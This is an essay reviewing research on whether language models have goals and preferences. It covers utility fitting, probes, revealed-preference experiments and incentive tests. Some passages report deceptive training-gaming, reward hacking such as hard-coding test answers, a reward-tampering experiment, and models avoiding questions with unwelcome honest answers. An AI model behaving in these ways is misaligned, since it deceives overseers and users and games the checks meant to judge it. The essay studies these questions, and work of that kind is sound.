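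A behaviorist could correctly say that the two robots have different dispositions, since only one would go to B in the third run. But we predicted that trip from the learned objective. A machine with no objective could follow a stored list (A, A, B, B, B) and behave just like the deceptive robot over these five runs. If we extended training to three runs and told both machines, the robot would go to A a third time, while the other machine would still go to B. It also makes no sense to call the other machine deceptive, because it doesn't go to A for the sake of anything.

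The argument also needs the learned objective to distinguish an honest system from a deceptive one. After enough training, a capable system will probably contain a description of what training rewards. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this description may become part of the system's objective, or only part of its beliefs about how training will judge it. Both can lead to the same behavior in training, so the difference between honesty and deception lies in how the system uses the description.

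None of this shows that such systems are likely. The robot needs an objective that extends beyond the current run, some understanding of what training selects for, and an expectation that training will end. Hubinger and colleagues ask separately whether these conditions are possible and whether they are probable. They also assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but admit that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

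### Why the training reward need not be the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues against expecting a program trained by reinforcement learning to want reward. He says that reward changes the program by strengthening the computations that led to the reward. He gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't computing anything about the button, there is no reason to expect it to start caring about the button.

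Training selects programs that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If a robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favors robots that seek the goal or seek red objects as much as robots that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but people mostly want other things.

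Turner defined a reward optimizer by its choices, as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Such an agent doesn't need to contain any representation of reward. But his reasons for doubting that training produces such agents were about mechanism. He limited the claim to certain common training methods and said he hadn't yet analyzed training that starts from a language model.

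Language models have since become known for "reward hacking", such as writing the expected answers to a test into a program instead of making the program work. In a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner replies that this behavior gets a high score on a badly specified task, but doesn't show that the model cares about the reward signal itself. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged its model Claude to tamper with its own reward, and Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a system that cared only about reward might still earn it by doing its tasks. Turner notes that nobody knows how to test reliably whether a model cares about reward itself, since different motives can lead to the same behavior. If a model writes that it should do something "to get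 higher reward", it may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, or it may just be using a common phrase for doing well.

He has also become less confident, because a language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer.

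*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent aims at from the measure of success that shapes the agent. After training ends, a system still aims at states, but the measure no longer shapes it. People keep learning throughout their lives, so they aim and are shaped at the same time, which may be why the two notions are easy to confuse.

### What it would take to find a desire

If a system's goal can differ from its training reward and from the objective its behavior suggests, we might look for the goal inside the network. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this means finding propositional attitudes. Believing that it is hot outside and wanting it to be hot outside, for example, are two attitudes to the same proposition. Finding the concepts that are active in a network isn't enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both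 active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the whole proposition isn't enough either, since a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or have one as its goal.

Chalmers proposes as a long-term aim a "thought logger" that would list a system's attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the list might include the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He compares this to Lewis's project of radical interpretation, and notes that the philosopher Donald Davidson's earlier version relied on behavior alone. We can know nearly all the facts about an AI system's computation, which is more than anyone has ever known about a human brain's.

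Theories of what an internal state represents usually appeal to information and use. A state meets the information condition for representing cheese if it is active when cheese is around, and the use condition if it drives behavior directed at cheese. For desires, the main principle is that a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Chalmers doesn't require the system to have a mind. He is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70, but he leaves open whether these are beliefs and desires in the full sense.

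He then reviews the methods available by early 2025, and finds that they do better with beliefs and concepts than with goals.

- A probe is a simple program that learns to read a fact from a network's activity. Researchers trained probes on a network that plays the board game Othello, and could read off whether there was a black tile on a given square. When they changed the activity to indicate a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile.
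- Causal tracing finds the parts of a network that matter most for an answer, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. By editing those parts, researchers got a language model to say that the tower is in Rome and to advise people to fly there. But the edit was fragile, and asking which tower Rome has didn't bring up the Eiffel Tower.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity down into millions of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively.
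- Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and may state goals as they do so. These statements are often incomplete, and sometimes give false reasons for what the model does.

The bridge feature clearly satisfies some use condition, since it changes what the model says. But a person can talk compulsively about a bridge without wanting anything to happen to it. Chalmers says it isn't obvious that this method identifies goals at all.

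Researchers could train the Othello probes because they knew where the tiles were. To train a probe for goals, they would need to already know the system's goals, and usually their only evidence of those is its behavior. Researchers have since trained probes to predict the utilities that fit a language model's choices, much as Padoa-Schioppa and Assad used monkeys' choices to work out what a drop of juice was worth to them. Any mistake in interpreting the choices carries over to the probe.

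Changing the network can provide better evidence. Suppose a network controls the mouse, and we think we have found one state that records where the cheese is and another that makes cheese the mouse's goal. If we change the first state to record the cheese as being on the left, the mouse should run left. If we change the second from cheese to water, the mouse should run to where it thinks the water is, even in a maze it has never seen. If the second change only makes the mouse turn left in the old corridor, we have probably found a habit of turning rather than a goal.

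## Testing language models for consistent choice, 2023–2026

Researchers infer a language model's utilities from its choices, and they can collect thousands of these for a few dollars. Each new conversation starts with no memory of the last. Since 2023, economists and computer scientists have given language models the consistency tests that economists designed for shoppers and investors.

### Budgets for GPT-3.5

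Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods in tasks about risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average CCEI, which is 1 for choices that fit a utility function, was above 0.997 in all four domains, higher than people scored in comparable experiments.

Andrews points out that these tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets, which makes them easier to pass. Suppose Ana has 10 to spend on rice and beans on each of two days. Rice costs 2 a kilo and beans cost 1 on the first day, and the prices are swapped on the second. Each day she picks a point on her budget line at random. She could afford her first bundle at the second day's prices only if it contains at least 3⅓ kilos of rice, which happens a third of the time. Similarly, she could afford her second bundle at the first day's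 prices only if it contains at least 3⅓ kilos of beans, which also happens a third of the time. Her choices violate GARP only if both happen, so she passes eight times in nine without having any preferences.

A model is less likely to pass by luck when the test uses more budgets and more goods, and Andrews accepts that Chen and colleagues used enough budgets for their purposes. But a model can also pass on any number of budgets by following a rule. It could always spend half on each good, like Ana with her envelopes, or spend everything on whichever good the question mentions first, provided the order never changes.

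### Portfolios and single letters

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, then draws token i with probability proportional to exp(uᵢ/τ), where uᵢ is the token's logit and τ, the temperature, controls how random the draw is. This is the Boltzmann model of human choice, with logits in place of expected utilities.

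In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios and answer with a single letter. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. Economists have to estimate a person's utilities, but Buchanan and Foster argue that they can read a model's utilities directly, as the logits of "A" and "B", if its weights are public.

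Reading the logits mainly saves having to repeat the question. The gap between two logits is τ times the logarithm of the odds of answering A rather than B, so anyone who asked the same question often enough could calculate it from the answers. The logits don't show what made A score higher, and the engineer's lookup table could store scores for "A" and "B" too. A mentalist would want to find an earlier state that represents the portfolios and affects those scores.

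Buchanan and Foster gave each model six tests, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Test | What a perfect score requires | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model always answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | If both letters stand for the same portfolio, the model is equally likely to pick either | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | The model favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for all |
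| Transitivity | If the model favours X over Y and Y over Z, it favours X over Z | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves from worse to better than another, the odds pass through even | 1.000 for all |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both others leaves the odds between them unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The first test can't detect gaps in a model's preferences, so it doesn't test the completeness axiom that Thornley and Bales disagree about. A model with no preference between two portfolios, like Ana with the egg and the album, will still print a letter if the prompt demands one, and it then passes.

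The last test is stricter than the conditions that Sen's dinner guest violated. Suppose a model favours a safe portfolio over a risky one by 4 to 1, but by only 2 to 1 when a bad third portfolio is added. The model still favours the safe one, but it scores 0.67. The lowest score, 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4, corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but that the strength of their preferences is not.

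They also fitted a utility function to each model's choices,

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30. With a β of 0.003, like that of Alibaba's Qwen 3, the second portfolio is better, by 8.9 to 5.6. With a β of 0.011, like that of Mistral's Ministral 3, the first is better, by 4.5 to 0.5. So an investor who leaves the decision to a model may get a different portfolio depending on which company built it.

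These are the models' answers without any reasoning beforehand, and Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the same preferences would survive deliberation.

### Choosing whatever comes first

The low reflexivity scores come from position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the best score before any further training, split its choices between two identical portfolios about 58 to 42. The larger Qwen 3 model picked the same letter almost every time. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. The bias matters more when the portfolios are almost equally good, because it can determine which one the investor gets.

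Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders to keep the bias out of most of their other tests. Suppose that being the safer portfolio adds 1 to an option's logit and being listed first adds 2. When the safer portfolio is listed first, as A, it leads B by 1 + 2 = 3. When it is listed second, as B, A leads by −1 + 2 = 1. Half the difference between these leads is 1, and Buchanan and Foster would take this as the model's real preference for safety, although the model chose A both times.

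This correction treats the portfolio as something the model has preferences about and the order of the options as a source of error. That is reasonable if the aim is to invest money, but the choices themselves don't require it. Armstrong and Mindermann had argued that an observer must decide which part of an agent's behaviour is preference and which is error, and the economists made that decision here. A trader, however, deals with the model's uncorrected choices. If the portfolios are close enough in value, the trader can list each new swap first and lead the model through a series of swaps back to the portfolio it started with, even if its corrected transitivity score is perfect.

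Models' choices depend on wording as well as order. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide money in simple games. Most models favoured equal splits, and they showed a stronger aversion to inequality than people do in similar experiments. But when the researchers hid the social context, or used control vectors to change a model's internal activity, its choices moved towards maximizing its own payoff.

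### Training for consistency

Buchanan and Foster also tried to give a model a particular attitude to risk. They trained Llama 3.1 8B until the gaps between its logits matched those implied by a utility function with a β they chose. For targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, they measured β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456 on portfolios the model hadn't seen in training. They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. Their own standard errors imply that neither does, but the misses are small. The model's reflexivity score also rose from 0.836 to above 0.98, so training can remove position bias.

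A behaviorist can say that the researchers changed the model's utility function. To show that they changed a general state representing its attitude to risk, the researchers would need to test the model on something other than portfolios, such as buying insurance.

In this experiment, someone had to choose the utility function. Andrews proposes training models to be consistent without choosing one. The trainer generates artificial choice problems without specifying the right answers, collects the model's answers, measures how badly they violate the axioms, and uses the result as a penalty in training.

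For beliefs, the penalty is the profit that a bookmaker could guarantee per dollar staked. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it won't. The bookmaker stakes 50 cents on each bet by selling the model a ticket that pays 50 cents if it rains and another that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. At the model's probabilities, the tickets sell for 30 cents and 25 cents. Exactly one will pay out, so he makes 5 cents in any weather, and the penalty is 0.05. For choices from budgets, the penalty is 1 minus the CCEI. Andrews proves that if the trainer draws prices at random from a continuous range and the model spends its whole budget, the CCEI will almost never equal 1 when GARP fails.

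A model could have consistent probabilities and consistent preferences but not combine them properly, so Andrews adds a third penalty that uses a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. The theorem gives an axiom that holds exactly when a single set of probabilities and a single concave utility function for money explain all of an agent's investments. Andrews found no one who had applied such a test to a language model.

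These penalties have an advantage over a list of separate consistency checks because, if a model's answers satisfy the relevant axiom, no further test of the same answers can show that they violate the same standard of rationality. Giving a different answer when a problem is reworded also counts as a violation. But Andrews would test consistency only within one role, such as that of a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that a model should give the same answers in every role. He cites Wen, who found in 2025 that assigning a model a specialist role made its choices from budgets much less consistent. It may therefore be a mistake to speak of a model as having one set of preferences.

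Andrews stresses that coherent choices can serve any objective. The probabilities and utilities of a perfectly consistent model "could be terrible". For example, a medical model that always recommends the treatment with the lowest chance of survival has no inconsistency to penalize. He therefore wants trainers to use the penalties alongside other training signals.

The penalties also do not restrict how the model chooses. Training will favour any change that lowers the penalty, including a fixed rule like the envelopes. If developers adopt Andrews's proposal, they will be training models to pass these tests, so passing will be weaker evidence that a model compares the options.

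### Making models do what they choose

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers. In each trial, a model chose between two tasks and then had to carry out the one it chose.

In the first experiment, the model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, for example 40 or 80 items. The three tedious tasks were converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals. The three creative tasks were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. For the same amount of text, models were usually more likely to pick the short version of a tedious task than of a creative one. This gap was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that didn't reason, though the second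 correlation could be chance (p = 0.10).

The second experiment offered models pairs of questions, most of them from the website Quora. To add questions on subjects that models choose themselves, Wang and colleagues asked the models to write about anything they liked. Another model labeled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative". Wang and colleagues then had a model write a question that each essay could answer, such as what is so special about fungi. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all nine kinds of human-written question. The leisure questions were also the only ones in this comparison that a model had written, so the way models phrase questions could explain part of the result.

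In a related analysis of 514 questions, models avoided those to which an honest answer would probably be unwelcome. Other things being equal, a model would pick such a question only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", because the model avoids the question instead of flattering the person who asked it. That description assumes a motive, but the analysis found only a disposition to pick other questions. Those questions may have something else in common that the labels missed, a limitation Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

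Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that the goals of training don't explain them. For instance, developers would presumably like a model to do tedious work, so their goals don't explain an aversion to it. But the researchers couldn't test the models before they were trained to be assistants, so they don't know when the preferences appeared.

They also counted cycles in the models' choices. More capable models had fewer cycles among the questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Mazeika and colleagues had found a similar trend in models' stated preferences in 2025.

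Position bias can produce cycles by itself. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and the experimenter tosses a coin to order each pair. The three pairs in a triple can then be ordered in eight equally likely ways, two of which produce a cycle, so the model's choices will be cyclic in a quarter of triples on average, whatever the options are. Some of the models came close to always picking the first option. In a third experiment, which used tasks from 44 occupations, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by a factor of 257.

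When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with a strong position bias, the correlation for questions was still −0.60. For the occupational tasks it was only −0.25 (p = 0.42), which shows no clear trend among the 13 remaining models. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because circular choices are incoherent whatever their cause. That is right for testing whether one ranking of the tasks fits the choices, but to test whether capable models have clearer preferences about the tasks, we have to remove the effect of the bias. The occupational results may mostly show that capable models are less affected by the order of a list, though 13 models are too few to rule out a real trend.

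### What counts as revealed

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, had also compared stated and revealed preferences. They asked models a general question, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and counted the answer as the stated preference. Then they described a particular case, in which the model controls a car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves and hits someone else, and counted the model's decision as the revealed preference. The two often differed.

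Wang and colleagues object that the second question is hypothetical too. No one gave the model a car, and its answer had no consequences. Some of the general questions also don't ask for a preference. One asks whether people care more about looks than about money when choosing a partner. In the matching case, the model is told that it is Peter and asked which of two women he likes. Believing that most people care more about looks is consistent with believing that Peter doesn't.

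*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on medical diagnosis. Given a patient's details, a model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. Suppose that the model can't defer, and that a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed illness as a loss of 4. If the patient is ill with probability p, diagnosing illness has an expected loss of 1 − p, and ruling it out has an expected loss of 4p. Diagnosing illness is better when p is above 0.2. So if a model starts to diagnose illness at 20%, we can infer that it treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm.

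That inference requires knowing the model's probabilities, which is Hausman's point about beliefs, so Yamin and colleagues asked the model for the probability in a separate conversation. The model may act on a different probability from the one it reports. If it reports 20% but acts on 40%, its real ratio is 1.5 to 1. Yamin and colleagues found that other ways of asking for the probabilities made little difference to their results. But Andrews cites earlier work by some of the same researchers in which models' reported probabilities did not fully explain their decisions.

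Yamin and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek R1, to Llama 4 Scout, and to GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. The models' decisions were fairly consistent. But when the researchers asked the models how they weighed the errors, the answers didn't match the weights that fitted their decisions. The models also had trouble adopting weights that a user gave them.

In another test, Yamin and colleagues gave the models better probabilities, or told them which weights to use, and compared the effect with what the researchers would expect if only the models' beliefs or only their weights had changed. This test resembles the functionalist requirement that new information should change an agent's choices but not its preferences. They report that the fitted weights helped predict how much changing the weights would improve the decisions, though the models weren't perfectly consistent.

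Wang and colleagues accept the medical study as a study of revealed preferences. But its choices had no more consequences than those in the car study, since no patient received a diagnosis and no pedestrian was hit. Both studies reveal preferences if a choice only has to be a decision about a particular case, and neither does if the choice must have consequences. The better reason to prefer the medical study is that it separates beliefs from preferences and tests whether the result predicts anything new.

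### Whether the model has a stake in its choice

Wang and colleagues claim that their design is incentive-compatible, meaning that participants do best by choosing what they really prefer. Suppose an economist offers Ana chocolate or wine and gives her whichever she picks. If she prefers wine but picks chocolate, she misses out on the wine. If the economist only asks which she prefers and gives her nothing, she loses nothing by answering falsely.

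This works because Ana cares what she gets. For the models, the stake is supposed to be the work itself, since a model that picks the list of 160 temperatures has to convert them. Wang and colleagues stopped the occupational tasks after 300 tokens to save money, but the models had no information about this when they chose. Wang and colleagues write that the choices have "real consequences for them, and they know this". But a model is worse off for choosing against its preference only if it cares what it does next, which is an assumption of the experiments.

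Wang and colleagues also define preferences as dispositions to choose, so that they don't have to discuss whether models are conscious. On that definition, a model has no separate state that its choice could misreport, so it needs no incentive to be truthful. The claim of incentive compatibility therefore requires a stronger, mentalist view, in which a preference is a state that a choice can misrepresent.

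A behaviorist still has a reason to make a model do the tasks it chooses. The model may choose differently when the question is only hypothetical, so its hypothetical answers may not predict which tasks it will take on.

The tedium experiment is the best evidence that having to do the work affects a model's choice. One could check this by telling the model that ordinary software will convert whichever list it picks. If models avoid long lists because they would have to write them out, the aversion should disappear. If it remains, they may be repeating how people write about boring chores. All three experiments required the model to do the work, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

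The question matters in practice because developers have begun to report such preferences. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards, its published reports on its models, compare tasks by helpfulness, harmlessness, difficulty, urgency and agency. In April 2026, Anthropic put the results for Claude Mythos Preview in a chapter on model welfare. *Task Preferences*, a summary of that part of the card, explains that models chose between pairs drawn from 3,600 artificial tasks. Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty predicted the choices best. Mythos Preview was the first model to show a statistically significant preference for tasks with more agency, such as complex and open-ended exploration. The May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 also covers task preferences, which *Opus 4.8 Part 2* discusses as part of model welfare.

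Such results can help a developer predict which tasks a model will choose. Treating them as evidence about welfare means assuming that a model is better off when it gets the task it would choose. Schipper's machine in the black box is a reason to doubt this assumption. It would help to know whether a model will do anything else to get the tasks it picks, such as work harder when they are the reward.

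## Whether the utilities measured in language models motivate them, 2025–2026

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued in *Utility Engineering* that language models have values of their own. They asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer and found that the answers fit a utility function. This evidence was simpler than that of Wang and colleagues, who a year later had models choose tasks and then carry them out. Other researchers have since tested whether such utilities affect anything besides the models' answers.

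### Fitting utilities to answers

Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked them to choose "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answers "A" appears indifferent.

Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome a range of utilities instead of a single number. The utility of x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the model picks x over y with probability

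P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a parrot has a mean of 1 and a goldfish a mean of 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then pick the parrot with probability Φ(1), or 84% of the time. A computer finds the means and variances that best fit the recorded answers, and the researchers check them against answers they had held back.

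The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each answer. Larger models were also more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness. But completeness allows indifference, so a model that finds two outcomes equally good and answers at random does not violate it.

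More capable models also came closer to maximizing expected utility. The utility fitted to their answers about a gamble was nearer to the average utility of its prizes. In 20 short scenarios, an opening situation could lead to either of two endings with different probabilities. These models tended to value each opening according to its likely endings. The pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. This suggests that the answers depend on what a model believes each situation will lead to, not only on how attractive each sentence sounds.

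Some of the values were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although the model might deny any such preference if asked directly. For each country, they fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives there. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the second, one life in the second has the same utility as ten in the first, because ln 10 is about 2.3. They concluded that "value systems have already emerged in AIs".

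The prompt complicates this reading because it described the options as observations about the world and asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. A model could therefore rank two rescues partly by what each suggests about the rest of the world, just as the man in Luce and Raiffa's restaurant example took frogs' legs on the menu as a sign of a good cook.

Critics made a more basic objection, that the study measured only what models say they prefer. Mazeika and colleagues agree that they relied mainly on stated preferences. An agent that maximizes utility should answer multiple-choice questions consistently, but an agent that does nothing except answer them might too. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.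 This shows that two ways of asking give similar results, but the choices were hypothetical, so the open questions also measured only stated preferences.

### What a probe can find

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to predict the fitted utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The researchers took this as evidence that the networks contain representations of utility.

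A successful probe shows that the utilities can be worked out from the network's activity, but not that the network works them out. Suppose a model prefers outcomes in which more people survive. A probe that reads off the number of survivors will predict the model's utilities well, but that number only describes the outcome. Or the network might represent the number of survivors and the cost of saving them separately, and only the probe combines the two. Even if the network contains a single number for how good an outcome is, that number may have no effect on the model's answer.

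Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tried to rule out these possibilities. They had Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000, and trained probes to predict the utilities fitted to those choices. On unseen tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. It stayed above 0.8 for tasks from a topic left out of training.

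To check whether the probe was only detecting the content of the task, the researchers trained a second one on the output of a separate program that represents what a text is about. This second probe predicted the utilities less well. The two probes also gave different results when the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character. They compared harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics by subtracting the harmless score from the harmful one.

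| | Gemma as its usual assistant | Gemma as the evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activity | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the content of the text | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The first probe began to score harmful tasks higher, as one would expect if it tracks how Gemma currently evaluates a task. The second probe's gap also shrank, so the wording of the conversation may explain part of the change, but not the first probe's reversal.

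The weights of a probe define a direction in the network's activity. In the most important test, Gilg and colleagues pushed Gemma's activity along that direction while the model read one task, and in the opposite direction while it read the other. As the push went from strongly against a task to strongly in its favour, the chance that Gemma chose that task rose from about 1% to about 99%. Pushes of the same size in a random direction had no effect.

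Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's recordings from monkeys did not include an intervention of this kind. The Gemma result is good evidence that the model has a state that ranks tasks and helps cause its choices. But the same method failed on Qwen, even though the probe had predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. So the probe's predictive accuracy was a poor guide to whether pushing along its direction would change a choice.

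### Preferences that change with the character

Gilg and colleagues' results also leave it unclear whether these preferences belong to the model or to the character it is playing. Gemma's weights stay the same when it plays the evil character, but its ranking of tasks then has a correlation of −0.15 with its usual ranking. A utility function fitted to a model's answers therefore describes the model in one role.

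The roles seem to share some internal mechanisms. The probe trained on the usual assistant predicted the evil character's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, which is weak but better than assuming that the character wants what the assistant wants. Pushing along the assistant's direction also changed the choices of all six characters tested, from about 5% to about 95% on average. We could imagine a program that has a different set of scores for each role but uses the same step to compare them.

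This account may not hold for other models. When the researchers used further training, rather than a prompt, to turn Qwen into a sadist, a probe trained on either version was useless on the other. They also think the direction is unlikely to represent obedience to the role a prompt describes, partly because pushing Gemma along the direction can make it choose a task that its role would lead it to reject.

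### Promising a model what it prefers

A state can decide which of two tasks Gemma completes without making Gemma try to bring anything about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first applied Mazeika and colleagues' method to seven models, fitting utilities for outcomes such as saving a number of animals or adopting a policy. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, saving 60 giant pandas had a utility of 1.70 and saving one king cobra had a utility of −2.29. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the models' answers that were left out of the fitting.

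Then they told each model that it was entering a competition. If judges chose its essay as the best, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. One version of the prompt named an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other named one from the bottom third. The models also wrote summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Three other language models compared each pair of texts without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

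Zhou and Ackerman ran several other comparisons to check that the quality of the writing could change and that the judges would notice.

| First prompt, compared with second | How often the first prompt's text won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome, compared with a less preferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| A request for the greatest possible effort, compared with no request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
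| "You are a world-class" writer, compared with "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful outcome, compared with no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| A preferred outcome, compared with funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

These figures leave out ties, which were common. In the main comparison, only 3,865 of 8,400 pairs had a winner. Counting each tie as half a win reduces the preferred outcome's advantage from 1.2 percentage points to about half a point.

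Asking for effort made the incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome made them less than two words longer. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays didn't increase the effect of preferred outcomes.

A utility maximizer would try equally hard in both versions of the main comparison if effort had no downside for it, because it would do its best in each. Suppose that extra effort raises a model's chance of winning from 20% to 30%, and that one outcome is 4 units better than nothing and the other 1 unit better. The effort is then worth 0.4 units in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so it is worth making in both. But the models weren't doing their best. Asking for effort easily improved on the children's hospital prompt, while preferred outcomes did not improve on it at all.

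The null result has one possible exception. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest difference in utility, the text for the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, attributes this to political policies that the models ranked very low, for which they seem to have written worse than usual. The models did not write better for preferred policies than they did with no stated outcome.

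### Whether the models believed the promise

One reader of the forum post suggested that the models could probably tell that no sponsor was going to save any pandas. This matters because an incentive works only on someone who expects to receive it, as with Ana's bet on the green paste.

The post's author gives two reasons to doubt this explanation. The harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing. When the models reasoned first, two other language models read their reasoning and judged that it rarely expressed suspicion and much more often seemed to take the story at face value.

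Neither reason is conclusive. One of the harmful outcomes was research into biological weapons that target ethnic groups. A model trained to avoid such topics might write a worse essay just because the prompt mentions one, whether or not it thinks anyone will fund the research. A model may also go along with a story as part of an exercise without believing or doubting it. The prompts also included the instruction to "focus solely on the essay topic", which an obedient model could take as a reason to ignore the sponsor.

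The request for effort is also an imperfect comparison. It tells the model to write the strongest essay it can, so a model can respond by following the instruction. To respond to the pandas, it has to work out that a better essay makes their rescue more likely and then write differently for that reason. The experiment showed that models follow the instruction but found no sign that they write differently to help the pandas.

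### What the null result counts against

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these methods do not find desires that motivate models the way similar preferences would motivate an animal. That seems right for the seven models and four kinds of writing they tested, though they left out the most advanced models because of the cost.

But the result doesn't refute mentalism. Some state in GPT-5.4 mini may rank the pandas above the cobra and cause it to answer "A", yet have no influence on how it writes. The experiment is evidence that any such state doesn't make the model put more effort into a task that would bring about the outcome ranked higher. Whether the state could still be a preference depends on which causal roles a functionalist considers essential.

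Behaviorists have as much reason to be careful. The fitted utilities summarize the answers very well, but anyone who used them to predict effort would have been wrong, just as no one could tell from the program's thousand short tasks what it would do when short tasks had long descriptions.

Gilg and colleagues' result is compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. Gilg and colleagues measured utilities for tasks that a model goes on to do, while Zhou and Ackerman measured utilities for events elsewhere that a model can at best help bring about. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't offer preferred tasks as the reward, so we don't yet know whether a model would work harder to get one. The forum post suggests a further difference, which is that a model that says it likes a task may in effect be predicting that it will do the task well.

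Zhou and Ackerman also infer that apparently misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. This doesn't follow for every use of a model, because one that ranks some people's lives far above others' could do harm without extra effort when someone asks it whom to help.

### Advice, refusals and reading tests

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested something close to that case. They asked five models from two companies, which they don't name, to compare 72 possible donation recipients. Pairwise choices and a direct ranking gave almost the same order (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92). In separate conversations, a simulated user asked each model which of two recipients to give money to. The advice closely matched the model's preferences (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98).

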